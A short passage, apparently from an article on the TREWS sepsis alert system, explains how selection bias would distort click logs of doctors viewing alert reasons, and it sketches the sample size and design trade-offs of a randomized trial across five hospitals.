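Logging clicks would be a simple improvement, but the results would be easy to misread. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts and opens the reasons only for the 20 that she doubts. She confirms four of these (20%) and 34 of the other 80 (43%). She was already doubtful when she opened the reasons, but the difference makes it look as if the reasons put her off.

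Hospitals would have to choose at random which alerts come with reasons. The five hospitals introduced TREWS one after another, and the developers could have shown the stars in some of them and not in others. A randomized trial would need about 3,500 true alerts with reasons and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 71% to 74% in the share of true alerts that doctors confirm. The five hospitals produced about 7,600 evaluated true alerts in two years, which is just enough if each alert is randomized separately. Doctors would then see the stars for some patients and not for others, and might apply what they learned from one patient to the next. Randomizing whole departments would avoid this but require many more hospitals.
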